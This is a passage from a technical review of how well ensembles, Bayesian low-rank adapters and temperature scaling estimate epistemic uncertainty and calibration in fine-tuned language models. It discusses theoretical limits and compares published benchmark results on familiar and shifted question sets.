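An ensemble trained on one dataset varies only $\gamma$, so it does not estimate the second term. For example, if a model learns a single frequency from 20 answers, 19 of them "yes", every seed ends at 95% and disagreement is zero. But if the true frequency were 80%, estimates from different samples of 20 would have a standard deviation of 9 percentage points.

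Jiménez and colleagues measured the shortfall by training models on 20 simulated datasets with ten seeds each. The variance across all 200 models was larger than the estimate from a ten-member deep ensemble. Bagging, which does vary the data, also gave too low an estimate, as did the other methods they tried. The missing term follows from the mathematics for ensembles trained on one dataset, but the size of the shortfall for the other methods was measured on small regression problems and may not carry over to language models.

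### A condition for trusting the estimates

Hoarau (2026) replies in *Can We Trust Our Models?* that users can trust these estimates locally if the model meets a condition called epistemic calibration. For yes/no questions, this means that among all questions that receive the same set of predictions from the ensemble, the share whose answer is "yes" equals the average of those predictions. This is stricter than ordinary calibration, which groups together all questions with the same average prediction, even if the ensemble members disagree far more on some than on others.

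If $r$ is the actual share of "yes" answers and $\bar q$ is the average prediction, then

$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_s (q_s - r)^2 = \mathrm{Var}(q_s) + (\bar q - r)^2$$

The condition makes the last term zero, so the members' variance equals their mean squared error. If two members give "yes" probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, their variance is 0.0025. If the answer is "yes" for 25% of such questions, the mean squared error is also 0.0025. If it is "yes" for 80%, the mean squared error is 0.305, and a check on labelled questions would show that the condition fails.

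This answers part of the objection. The predictions alone can't reveal bias, but labelled data can when the bias affects a whole group of questions in the same direction. Bias can still go undetected when errors within a group cancel. Suppose that out of every 15 questions with predictions of 0.3 and 0.2, four have a true probability of 0.8 and eleven have 0.05. The true probabilities average exactly 0.25, so the condition holds. But on the four questions, the members are 0.683 nats from the truth, while their disagreement is 0.007 nats. Hoarau describes the result as complementary to the objection and acknowledges that the condition averages the truth over inputs with the same predictions. The result therefore doesn't establish that the estimate is right for an individual patient.

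Hoarau proves that in an epistemically calibrated model, the spread of the predictions carries no information about the answer beyond what the average provides. On yes/no questions, disagreement would then not help find errors once the averaged confidence is known. If a study finds that it does help, the ensemble in that study can't be epistemically calibrated.

Checking the condition is harder than checking ordinary calibration, because the number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of members. Hoarau tested the condition on simulated data and two sets of small images. Bayesian logistic regression was almost perfectly calibrated in this sense on simulated data that matched its assumptions, but did poorly on photographs. A language model that passes on familiar questions could also fail on unfamiliar ones, where developers usually have no labels to check its answers against.

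### What a posterior around one solution leaves out

A posterior can be very narrow and still be centred on the wrong answer. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues cite a theorem that the posterior can concentrate around the best model in a family even when none of the models is correct, with a variance inversely proportional to the amount of data.

For example, suppose an adapter can't distinguish two equally common kinds of scan. The true probability of "yes" is 0.8 for one and 0.2 for the other, so the adapter's best answer is 0.5 for both. After 100 training scans, the posterior's standard deviation around 0.5 is about 0.05, and after 10,000 it is about 0.005. Disagreement between posterior samples falls from 0.005 nats to 0.00005, but the predictions don't improve, and the reducible loss stays at 0.193 nats on every scan.

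Neural networks violate the theorem's assumptions, since many different settings of the weights produce the same function. The theorem therefore describes a possible problem for fine-tuned models but doesn't prove that their posteriors behave this way.

The solutions that such a posterior misses can contribute far more to epistemic uncertainty than the variation it samples. Suppose two adapters fit the training data equally well but give the answer to a new question probabilities of 0.95 and 0.30. The mutual information between the answer and the choice of adapter is 0.26 nats. Two samples from around the first adapter might give 0.93 and 0.97, for a mutual information of 0.004 nats. Drawing a thousand samples there instead of ten would estimate this smaller value more precisely but would still miss the second adapter.

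The members of a fine-tuning ensemble may reach several solutions, but they all start from the same pretrained model. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that language models disagree less when they share more of their training history.

### When disagreement depends on the training procedure

Ensemble members can agree even when they all lack relevant information. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this for models trained over many related tasks. For example, each task might involve a new type of scanner. In half of the tasks, a certain mark on the scan means fluid 90% of the time, and in the other half it means fluid only 10% of the time. The examples that come with each task are all from older scanners and don't show which half the task belongs to.

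The best prediction for a new scan with the mark is 50%, so training pushes every member towards 50% and their disagreement towards zero. But the uncertainty is largely epistemic, because a few labelled scans from the new machine would show which rule applies. A faithful sample from the posterior would contain some members at 90% and some at 10%, giving a mutual information of 0.368 nats. In Young's experiment with eight small networks, disagreement fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end.

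This construction also shows that whether more data would help depends on the kind of data. Any number of extra scans from the old machines would leave the uncertainty unchanged. Young concludes that we need to specify which data could reduce epistemic uncertainty, and that a developer can't tell from a single score whether to collect more of the same kind of examples or a different kind.

The theorem assumes that training converges to a unique best predictor. Fine-tuning on one small dataset is closer to the opposite case, where many solutions fit perfectly. For this case, Young analyses a linear model with more weights than training examples. Each member starts from random weights with standard deviation $\alpha$ and trains until it fits the data exactly. The variance of the members' predictions for an input $x$ is then

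$$\alpha^2 \lVert P x \rVert^2$$

where $Px$ is the part of $x$ that no combination of the training inputs can reproduce. If the true weights came from a Gaussian prior with standard deviation $\tau$, the exact posterior variance would be $\tau^2 \lVert Px \rVert^2$. The ensemble is therefore wrong by a factor of $(\alpha/\tau)^2$, and doubling the scale of the starting weights quadruples the reported uncertainty.

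Young reads this as evidence that disagreement follows the training procedure instead of epistemic uncertainty. That is right about the size of the disagreement but too pessimistic about how it ranks inputs. Under the Gaussian prior, the two formulas are proportional, so the ensemble ranks inputs correctly even when its scale is wrong. The wrong scale would not affect AUROC, which depends only on the ranking.

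In the same linear model, training never changes the part of the weights that the data leave undetermined, so members that start with identical weights end with identical weights. Fully fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model would therefore not disagree at all, even on inputs that the training data do not constrain. Real networks are not linear, and training on the data in different orders makes the copies differ somewhat. Adapters differ more because each starts with its own random matrix $A$. But the formula for $\alpha$ doesn't apply directly to adapters, and there is no general reason for the scale of $A$ to match the uncertainty that remains after fine-tuning on the data.

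*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) also distinguishes the variance of such ensembles from more established measures of uncertainty. Young notes that an ensemble can be a sample from the posterior if its starting weights are drawn from the prior and training keeps each member anchored to its own starting weights, but standard fine-tuning meets neither condition.

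### Why disagreement may collapse in larger models

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, first considers an ensemble in which each member is the average of $M$ separately trained models. He proves that as $M$ grows, every average approaches the same value, so the disagreement between the averages goes to zero.

For example, let individual models answer 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chance. The mutual information between single models is 0.37 nats. If each member averages 64 of them, most members give a probability between 0.45 and 0.55, and the mutual information is about 0.005 nats. The individual models disagree as much as before, but their disagreement is now inside the members, where a comparison of final outputs can't find it:

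$$I_{\text{total}} = I_{\text{between groups}} + I_{\text{within groups}}$$

Kirsch confirmed the effect by dividing 24 image classifiers into groups. Larger groups had lower disagreement on images from another dataset and were slightly worse at detecting them.

He then conjectures that a single large network does something similar, because its wide layers combine many internal units, which may act like an average over smaller models. If so, an ensemble of large networks would be an ensemble of ensembles, and disagreement between its members would shrink as the networks grew, whether or not their epistemic uncertainty fell.

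The evidence fits this conjecture without establishing it. In ensembles of ten networks trained on handwritten digits, wider networks disagreed less while their accuracy stayed about the same. Kirsch also extracted ten smaller models from one wide network, by choosing different subsets of its weights, and recovered nearly as much disagreement as ten separately trained networks had. However, the search deliberately favoured subsets that differed from one another, so it shows that such models can be found inside the network but not that the network was averaging them. The wider ensembles were also slightly better at detecting unfamiliar images, so disagreement scores can be smaller overall and still rank inputs correctly.

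Kirsch also draws a parallel, which he calls speculative, with the theory of infinitely wide networks, where under certain conditions all random initializations lead to the same function. The parallel can't hold for every initialization scheme, because the disagreement in Young's linear model depends on the scale of the initial weights and doesn't disappear just because the model has more weights.

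None of these experiments used language models or fine-tuning. A simpler explanation for lower disagreement in a large language model is that it has learned more. Distinguishing between the two explanations requires an estimate of the remaining error that doesn't come from the ensemble.

### Why a loss function can't reward honest epistemic uncertainty

Another approach would be to train a model to report its epistemic uncertainty directly. This works for ordinary probabilities because expected NLL is lowest when the model reports the true probabilities. A loss is proper if reporting the true probabilities always minimizes the expected loss, and strictly proper if every other report gives a higher expected loss.

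To express epistemic uncertainty, the model would have to output a distribution over probabilities, such as equal weight on 60% and 80%. Evidential methods, which output the parameters of such a distribution for each input, try to learn this from ordinary labels. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) prove that this fails with the obvious loss, which averages the usual loss over the distribution. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, equal weight on 60% and 80% gives an average loss of 0.636 nats, while putting all the weight on 70% gives 0.611. The loss is therefore lowest when the model expresses no uncertainty about the probability of heads, whether it has seen ten flips or ten thousand.

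Adding a penalty for certainty to every example doesn't solve the problem. Bengs and colleagues prove that the model still reports zero uncertainty if the penalty is too weak, and never becomes certain if it is too strong. Their proofs don't rule out a range in between that works. The reported uncertainty therefore depends in large part on the penalty the developer chooses. In simulations with a fair coin, a very weak penalty gave zero uncertainty after ten flips, while a strong one left the reported distribution's entropy at about half its maximum after 100,000.

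Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) look for a result that covers all losses. Suppose one learner is sure that a coin is fair, while another knows that it has either two heads or two tails, with even odds, but not which. Both give heads a 50% probability on the next flip, so under the paper's definition of expected loss, any given report has the same expected loss for both. No loss can therefore make each learner's honest report its only best choice, so a strictly proper loss for epistemic uncertainty can't exist if the feedback is a single observed answer.

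Bengs and colleagues also state a stronger theorem, that a loss can't be proper even in the weaker sense if it meets either of two sets of conditions. They acknowledge that these conditions don't cover every loss, and the first set seems too broad. On yes/no questions, the Brier score of the average reported probability meets the first set, yet it never penalizes an honest report. It also doesn't reward honesty about epistemic uncertainty, because it gives the same score to every report with the same average.

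The results apply most directly to evidential methods, including deep evidential regression, which Bengs and colleagues treat as a special case. They don't apply in the same way to ensembles, because each member learns ordinary probabilities from a standard loss. Disagreement is a by-product of having several members, and training doesn't reward them for disagreeing by the right amount.

BLoB is an intermediate case. As in the coin example, minimising the expected loss alone would usually remove the noise, and only the KL penalty preserves it. But that penalty comes from a prior over weights, and Bengs and colleagues distinguish this kind of penalty from one applied separately to each example, as in *C-LoRA*.

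Bengs and colleagues suggest that learning about epistemic uncertainty has to be Bayesian and depend on a prior, which they consider a likely implication of their results but don't prove. Choosing the prior or noise scale by its negative log-likelihood on held-out questions doesn't remove this dependence, because that score is computed from the averaged prediction, which can be the same whether the models agree or disagree.

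## Benchmark tests on familiar questions

Most published evidence for ensembles and Bayesian adapters comes from scoring the averaged prediction on new questions of the same kind as the training questions. By this measure, several Bayesian methods do far better than ordinary fine-tuning. Their advantage over temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, is much smaller and sometimes disappears.

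### The standard test

Yang and colleagues established the usual test when they introduced Laplace-LoRA. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B separately on six datasets: two sizes of Winogrande, two difficulty levels of the ARC school-science questions, OpenBookQA (elementary science) and BoolQ (yes/no questions about a short passage). They focused mainly on datasets with fewer than 10,000 training questions, the smallest of which has 640. For each test question, they took the model's scores for the possible answers, such as the letters A to D, and rescaled them into probabilities that sum to 1. This turns a text generator into a classifier, so accuracy, expected calibration error (ECE) and negative log-likelihood (NLL) are easy to compute. Samplawski and colleagues note that essentially all later work on Bayesian adapters uses the same test.

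On the small Winogrande set, ordinary fine-tuning had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.312 after 5,000 steps. Monte Carlo dropout lowered it to 0.294, an ensemble of three adapters to 0.247, and Laplace-LoRA to 0.021. All four methods had an accuracy of 67% to 68%.

The NLL results are similar. A single adapter scored 3.15 on average and the ensemble 2.46, so the spread, the part of the loss that averaging removes, was about 0.69, less than a quarter of the single adapter's loss. Laplace-LoRA scored 0.60 with one adapter, so most of the ensemble's remaining loss probably came from overconfidence that its members shared.

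Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in an ensemble of five adapters on the larger LLaMA-13b. Its ECE was 0.06 on CommonsenseQA, which had 8,741 training questions. On two MMLU subsets with about 400 training questions each, its ECE was 0.28 (social sciences) and 0.40 (science and mathematics).

The second of these figures comes from a subset on which accuracy was 41%. If the miscalibration was all overconfidence, the ensemble's average confidence there was about 81%. Even if it was 100% confident in every correct answer, its confidence in its wrong answers must have averaged at least 68%, so the five adapters tended to favour the same wrong option. Wang and colleagues tried up to 20 adapters and found that each extra one helped less.

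### Results for the main methods

Zhang and colleagues ran the older methods and several newer ones on Llama-3.1-8B, so their results are easier to compare than figures from separate papers. The table shows their average results over the six datasets.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 85.1% | 0.121 | 0.73 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 85.2% | 0.112 | 0.67 |
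| Ensemble | 85.8% | 0.102 | 0.56 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 84.5% | 0.055 | 0.78 |
| BLoB | 84.5% | 0.047 | 0.43 |
| Training-Free Bayesianization | 84.3% | 0.049 | 0.42 |
| C-LoRA | 84.3% | 0.089 | 0.55 |
| DALorRA | 85.1% | 0.041 | 0.43 |

The ensemble was the most accurate, but it lowered ECE by only about a sixth. BLoB and Training-Free Bayesianization more than halved ECE and reduced accuracy by about half a point or slightly more. DALorRA, Zhang and colleagues' own method, was as accurate as ordinary fine-tuning and had the lowest ECE. Its ECE was only slightly lower than BLoB's, and on several datasets the difference was within the variation between runs.

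One of the ARC-Easy figures that Zhang and colleagues list for Laplace-LoRA is probably wrong. They give an accuracy of 91%, an ECE of 0.053 and an NLL of 1.04. With confidence that close to accuracy, the NLL on wrong answers would have to average more than 8. The model would then typically be giving the correct option a probability below 1 in 3,000 on those questions, which is implausible for a method that softens predictions.

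Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues report that ScalaBL matches or beats earlier methods on the newer Qwen2.5 models while adding about 2,000 times fewer parameters than BLoB. Lin and colleagues report that Bayesian-LoRA lowers ECE by up to 84% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. That figure comes from one dataset, the small Winogrande set, where ECE fell from 0.308 to 0.049. On the same set, temperature scaling alone lowered ECE to 0.128 and Laplace-LoRA lowered it to 0.078.

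Bayesian-LoRA compares less favourably elsewhere. On ARC-Challenge its ECE was 0.092, twice the 0.046 of temperature scaling. On the small Winogrande set its NLL was 0.79, worse than the 0.693 obtained by giving both options 50%. However, it had the highest accuracy on five of the six datasets.

### Datasets that leave little to learn

Samplawski and colleagues built Bayesian Adaptation Gym partly because they doubted that the standard test could distinguish good methods from simple ones. They compared ordinary fine-tuning (with and without weight decay), temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles, Laplace-LoRA, Training-Free Bayesianization, BLoB and ScalaBL. They used five sizes of Qwen3 for text, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and three models that also accept images, from 2 to 8 billion parameters.

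Each ensemble had ten adapters, and the other sampling methods drew ten samples per prediction. Samplawski and colleagues took each method's settings from its original code and averaged the results over four random seeds. Changing the adapters' rank made little difference, and Gemma 3 models gave broadly similar results.

Samplawski and colleagues' first finding is that ARC-Challenge, ARC-Easy, OpenBookQA and BoolQ had little headroom, their term for the improvement that fine-tuning makes over the pretrained model. They left BoolQ out of their results for this reason and because its long passages took a lot of compute to run. On OpenBookQA, all the methods had between 91.9% and 92.5% accuracy with the 8-billion-parameter model.

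Samplawski and colleagues argue that when a model already knows the material, Bayesian fine-tuning is mostly a computationally intensive way to calibrate it. Datasets of familiar questions are also a poor test of epistemic uncertainty, because the model's remaining mistakes probably come from gaps in pretraining, which the posterior doesn't account for.

The benchmark therefore adds Circuit Logic and SymbolicRegressionQA, where fine-tuning helps a lot, and MathVerse and MMStar, which stay hard even after fine-tuning. A model can answer MMStar's questions only by understanding the image.

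The Bayesian methods had one of their better results on MathVerse. With the 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 51% after ordinary fine-tuning, 57% with BLoB or an ensemble, and 58% with ScalaBL. Temperature scaling can't produce this kind of accuracy gain. The test set has only 315 questions and results varied by two to three points between runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

This benchmark probably underrates ensembles on at least some tasks. When an ensemble averages its members' probabilities, its NLL can't be higher than their average NLL, because it equals that average minus a measure of the members' spread, which is never negative. Yet on SymbolicRegressionQA the ensemble had an NLL of 0.132, while ordinary adapters averaged 0.092. The ensemble's members must therefore have been worse on average than the ordinary adapters.

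### Temperature scaling as a competitor

On OpenBookQA, Samplawski and colleagues found that temperature scaling was competitive with BLoB and Training-Free Bayesianization at every model size. The table gives the negative log-likelihood (NLL).

| Model size | Ordinary fine-tuning | Temperature scaling | BLoB | Training-Free Bayesianization | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.213 | 0.782 | 0.741 | 0.909 | 1.063 |
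| 1.7 billion | 0.637 | 0.506 | 0.506 | 0.535 | 0.616 |
| 4 billion | 0.613 | 0.292 | 0.294 | 0.429 | 0.463 |
| 8 billion | 0.350 | 0.221 | 0.217 | 0.268 | 0.285 |
| 14 billion | 0.281 | 0.158 | 0.159 | 0.188 | 0.131 |

BLoB had a lower negative log-likelihood (NLL) than temperature scaling on the smallest model. On the other four models, the two methods' NLLs differed by at most 0.004. The ensemble had the best score in the table's last row, partly because its accuracy was about one point higher than a single adapter's.

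The radiology questions gave a similar result. Temperature scaling had brought the NLL there down to 0.270, and BLoB reached 0.276 and ScalaBL 0.265.

Older results on Llama2-7B were somewhat better for the Bayesian methods. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, BLoB had a lower NLL than temperature scaling on all six datasets and a lower ECE on five. Part of the gain in NLL came from BLoB's higher accuracy. The largest difference in NLL was on OpenBookQA, where BLoB scored 0.50 and temperature scaling 0.67, but BLoB also answered more questions correctly (81.5% compared with 77.7%).

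### The need for held-out labels

One argument for Bayesian methods is that temperature scaling needs labelled questions that the model has not trained on, and these are scarce in the cases where overconfidence is worst. Holding back a fifth of the small Winogrande set, for example, leaves 512 questions for training and 128 for fitting the temperature. Laplace-LoRA can avoid holding back questions by choosing its prior precision from the training data.

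Yang and colleagues tested Llama2-7B in two set-ups. In the first, they trained on all the data for 5,000 steps. In the second, they held back 20% of the data to choose the best checkpoint and to fit the temperature or the prior. The table gives the NLL.

| Method | Labels held back | Winogrande, small | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | Winogrande, medium | OpenBookQA | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
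| Ordinary fine-tuning | None | 3.15 | 3.28 | 1.26 | 1.51 | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| Laplace-LoRA | None | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 20% | 2.75 | 1.64 | 0.54 | 2.43 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Temperature scaling | 20% | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 20% | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.34 |

Without any held-out labels, Laplace-LoRA scored better than temperature scaling on four datasets and worse on two. When both methods had the same labels, Laplace-LoRA scored better on all six, by 0.01 to 0.05. These results support the reply, at least for this model.

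The reply also exposes a weakness in the Winogrande results from Bayesian Adaptation Gym. Samplawski and colleagues fitted the temperature on 30,164 held-out questions, even for adapters trained on only 160. Anyone with that many labels would train on more than 160 questions. The 8-billion-parameter model had an NLL of 0.636 after training on 160 questions and temperature scaling, compared with 0.362 after ordinary fine-tuning on 10,234. The comparison is fairer on the benchmark's other tasks, where the held-out sets had between 225 and 1,000 questions.

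Another flaw in the Winogrande test probably puts temperature scaling at a disadvantage. The held-out questions used to fit the temperature probably differed from the test questions, perhaps by being easier, so the fitted temperature was wrong for the test. After the 0.6-billion-parameter model had trained on 10,234 questions, temperature scaling raised its NLL from 0.700 to 0.750. Chance can hardly explain this increase, because the temperature was fitted on 30,164 labels and the fit could have left the scores unchanged.

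Laplace-LoRA doesn't choose its prior reliably either. In Bayesian Adaptation Gym, Laplace-LoRA had an ECE between 0.32 and 0.46 on the two ARC datasets for models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The largest model answered 90% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly, but its average confidence must have been only about 44%. Its NLL was 0.851, compared with 0.544 for ordinary fine-tuning.

A likely cause is that these models fit the ARC training questions almost perfectly, which leaves too little curvature in the loss to limit the variance. A developer who used Laplace-LoRA to avoid holding out labeled data would have had no held-out labels for detecting the problem.

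### More training data

Winogrande's training sets come in nested sizes and share one test set, so researchers can measure the effect of adding data. Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model on four of these training sets. The table gives the NLL.

| Training questions | Ordinary fine-tuning | Temperature scaling | Ensemble | Laplace-LoRA | BLoB | ScalaBL | Training-Free Bayesianization |
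|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 3.03 | 0.64 | 2.54 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 2.06 |
| 640 | 2.61 | 0.58 | 1.80 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 1.87 |
| 2,558 | 1.42 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.99 |
| 10,234 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.36 |

With 160 or 640 training questions, ordinary fine-tuning did very badly, and the better Bayesian methods did much better. With 10,234 questions, all the methods scored between 0.34 and 0.39. Samplawski and colleagues conclude that Bayesian adapters are most useful when training data are scarce.

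This should happen if the methods capture epistemic uncertainty. But the runs on larger training sets also repeated each question far fewer times, so models with ordinary fine-tuning were much less overconfident and the other methods had less to correct.

The advantage on the smallest set is also relative to a very poor starting point. BLoB, ScalaBL and Training-Free Bayesianization all had an NLL above 0.693 there, which is worse than assigning 50% to each option, even though they chose the correct answer more than 70% of the time. Only temperature scaling and Laplace-LoRA had an NLL below 0.693.

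Ensembling ten separately trained adapters helped little. On the smallest set, the ensemble had an accuracy of 71% and an ECE of 0.252. By the same calculation as for MMLU, its average confidence in its wrong answers was at least 88%. This average should have been much lower if the members disagreed where they lacked knowledge.

Training-Free Bayesianization performed much worse than BLoB in this test but matched it in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues. Its results depend heavily on how overconfident the original adapter is.

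### Good calibration without knowledge

A good ECE can be misleading. After training on 640 Winogrande questions, the smallest Qwen3 model had an accuracy of 57% and an ECE of 0.401 with ordinary fine-tuning. With BLoB, its accuracy was 50% and its ECE was 0.016, the lowest of all the methods. The BLoB model had learned nothing useful about the task. Its NLL of 0.694 is almost exactly what a model gets by assigning 50% probability to each answer every time.

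Larger models answer most of these questions correctly, so nearly all of the small model's uncertainty was epistemic. The benchmark scores can't show whether BLoB represented this uncertainty as epistemic, because they would be the same whether its ten samples gave conflicting answers or all gave a probability of 50%.

DALorRA has the same problem. Zhang and colleagues replaced its random switches with their average values, which leaves one fixed model and no disagreement. Calibration remained competitive, so much of the improvement must come from the weights learned during training, as with BLoB.

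Temperature scaling can match these scores without identifying any question on which the model lacks knowledge. It doesn't change how yes/no questions rank by confidence. With four options, the ranking can change slightly, but the change still depends only on the scores the model had already produced. For example, suppose a model gives its first choice 60% on one question and divides the rest evenly among the other three options, while on another question it gives 58% to one option and 42% to a second. At a temperature of 2, the first confidence falls to 41% and the second to 54%, so their order reverses.

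The standard tables don't report whether disagreement finds errors that the averaged confidence misses. Bayesian Adaptation Gym goes further than most by also changing the inputs and using disagreement to choose training examples, but its results on familiar questions don't report this either.

### Time and memory

All the sampling methods in Bayesian Adaptation Gym were much slower than a single adapter because they ran the model ten times per question, and none was clearly faster than the others. They needed hardly any extra memory because the samples ran one after another.

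Zhang and colleagues timed the methods on the small Winogrande set. Predicting the test answers took 104 seconds with an ordinary adapter, 1,058 with BLoB and 810 with DALorRA. Training with BLoB took only 6% longer than ordinary fine-tuning, and training with DALorRA took 28% less time.

Lin and colleagues report that prediction with Laplace-LoRA takes 4.4 times as long as with an ordinary adapter, while BLoB with four samples takes 6.3 times as long and Bayesian-LoRA with four samples takes 2.8 times as long. In Bayesian Adaptation Gym, Laplace-LoRA's memory use during prediction rose steeply with model size.

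Yang and colleagues had reported only 1% to 5% more memory and about 10% more time, but they measured the overhead of fine-tuning and collecting curvature. Samplawski and colleagues measured the overhead of prediction, which recurs with every question. Temperature scaling adds only a division to each prediction, and Samplawski and colleagues consider it the simpler choice for developers who mainly want a well-calibrated classifier and can collect a held-out set.

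## Tests on shifted and rare inputs

Deployed models receive kinds of input that were absent from their fine-tuning data, and good benchmark scores are weak evidence of how they will handle it. Studies of these out-of-distribution inputs often mix three questions: whether confidence stays calibrated, whether uncertainty is still higher for wrong answers than for right ones, and whether it is higher for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. A method can do well on one question and badly on another.

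### Calibration, ranking and detection

Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner. On scans from the old one, the model was right 90% of the time and gave every answer a confidence of 90%. The table shows four possible outcomes on the new scans. The error AUROC measures how well uncertainty ranks wrong answers above right ones among the new scans, and the detection AUROC measures how well uncertainty ranks new scans above old ones.

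| Accuracy on new scans | Confidence on new scans | ECE | Error AUROC | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% on every answer | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 90% on every answer | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 60% on every answer | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 60% | 95% on right answers, 91% on wrong ones | 0.39 | 1 | 0 |

A low detection score is a problem only if accuracy has dropped. Detection fails in both of the first two rows. In the first row, the model works as well on the new scanner as on the old one, so its uncertainty need not rise and the failure to detect the new scans is harmless. In the second row, the failure is dangerous because accuracy is only 60%.

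The last row has the worst possible detection score and poor calibration, yet a doctor who rechecked the least certain 40% of answers would find every error. If every answer had the same 60% confidence, she would know that the new scans are risky but not which ones to recheck.

### From elementary science to university subjects

To test shifted inputs, researchers usually fine-tune a model on OpenBookQA, which covers elementary science, and then evaluate it on the ARC school-science questions and on subjects from MMLU. Zhang and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B, treating ARC as a small shift and college chemistry and physics as a large one. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE).

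| Method | OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | Chemistry | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.098 | 0.145 | 0.108 | 0.325 | 0.384 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.098 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.309 | 0.331 |
| Ensemble | 0.082 | 0.114 | 0.072 | 0.189 | 0.268 |
| C-LoRA | 0.065 | 0.071 | 0.056 | 0.265 | 0.303 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.089 | 0.078 | 0.078 | 0.145 | 0.132 |
| Training-Free Bayesianization | 0.045 | 0.071 | 0.049 | 0.153 | 0.163 |
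| BLoB | 0.034 | 0.070 | 0.051 | 0.148 | 0.123 |
| DALorRA | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.038 | 0.146 | 0.155 |
| SoRA | 0.087 | 0.074 | 0.083 | 0.139 | 0.162 |

ARC-Challenge is hardly a shift from OpenBookQA. After ordinary fine-tuning on OpenBookQA, the model answered 81.5% of ARC-Challenge questions correctly, compared with 81.1% after fine-tuning on ARC-Challenge itself. Fine-tuning on OpenBookQA also gave a slightly lower calibration error (0.145 compared with 0.164), possibly because OpenBookQA has more than four times as many training questions.

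Chemistry and physics are much harder. The accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning dropped from 88% on OpenBookQA to 46% on chemistry and 42% on physics, and its ECE more than tripled. C-LoRA's ECE rose from 0.065 to 0.265 on chemistry and 0.303 on physics, which is better than ordinary fine-tuning but worse than the plain ensemble. On OpenBookQA, C-LoRA had been better calibrated than the ensemble. It probably lost this advantage because its noise, which is meant to represent aleatoric uncertainty, comes from small networks trained only on OpenBookQA questions.

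Monte Carlo dropout was almost as badly calibrated as ordinary fine-tuning. The other five methods have an ECE between 0.12 and 0.17 on the two subjects, and the differences among them mean little because the tests are small. The chemistry test has 100 questions and the physics test 102, which Zhang and colleagues sort into 15 confidence groups. With so few questions per group, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.11 by chance alone, if its confidences were spread evenly between 25% and 100%. BLoB and DALorRA may therefore be close to calibrated on these subjects. Laplace-LoRA's row deserves less weight because its ARC figures have the same mismatch between ECE and negative log-likelihood (NLL) as its results on familiar questions.

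The results look worse on NLL. Uniform guessing, with 25% on each of the four options, would score 1.39. Ordinary fine-tuning did worse than that, with 1.91 on chemistry and 2.25 on physics, as did C-LoRA (1.66 and 1.88) and the ensemble (1.40 and 1.50). BLoB, Training-Free Bayesianization and DALorRA did a little better, at 1.23 to 1.34.

SoRA, which isn't a Bayesian method, has the lowest ECE and NLL on chemistry. It trains a single adapter with a penalty that switches off unneeded components, so it makes one fixed prediction and has no disagreement to measure. This came with lower accuracy on ARC-Challenge, at 70%. Still, its result shows a model can be fairly well calibrated under a large shift without any estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

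Zhang and colleagues did not include temperature scaling, but Samplawski and colleagues did in a similar test with Qwen3 models and a corrected version of five MMLU subjects. The table gives the NLL of the 8-billion-parameter model after training on OpenBookQA.

| Method | OpenBookQA | Biology | Computer science | Chemistry | Mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.350 | 0.558 | 1.230 | 1.063 | 1.638 | 1.692 |
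| Temperature scaling | 0.221 | 0.387 | 0.764 | 0.710 | 1.028 | 0.965 |
| Ensemble | 0.285 | 0.438 | 1.091 | 0.985 | 1.419 | 1.466 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.245 | 0.412 | 0.844 | 0.784 | 1.042 | 0.992 |
| Training-Free Bayesianization | 0.268 | 0.422 | 0.984 | 0.921 | 1.321 | 1.291 |
| BLoB | 0.217 | 0.336 | 0.949 | 0.852 | 1.115 | 1.215 |
| ScalaBL | 0.210 | 0.304 | 0.861 | 0.734 | 1.053 | 1.039 |

Temperature scaling had the lowest NLL averaged over the five unfamiliar subjects, at 0.77, followed by ScalaBL at 0.80, Laplace-LoRA at 0.81, BLoB at 0.89 and the ensemble at 1.08. Temperature scaling also came first with the 4- and 14-billion-parameter models. With the two smallest models, BLoB or ScalaBL was ahead by about 0.02.

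This is a surprisingly good result for a single temperature fitted on elementary science questions, since Jin and colleagues found that a temperature fitted on other data can make calibration worse. The temperature probably worked here because the questions have the same format and the model was overconfident on all the subjects.

No method kept its calibration, though. BLoB's ECE rose from 0.033 on OpenBookQA to 0.223 on physics, while its accuracy fell from 92% to 58%. Temperature scaling's ECE rose from 0.033 to 0.169. If BLoB's miscalibration on physics was all overconfidence, its average confidence there was still about 80%, so its confidence fell less than half as far as its accuracy. It should have fallen much further if it closely reflected what the model didn't know.

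### Noisy images and a change of notation

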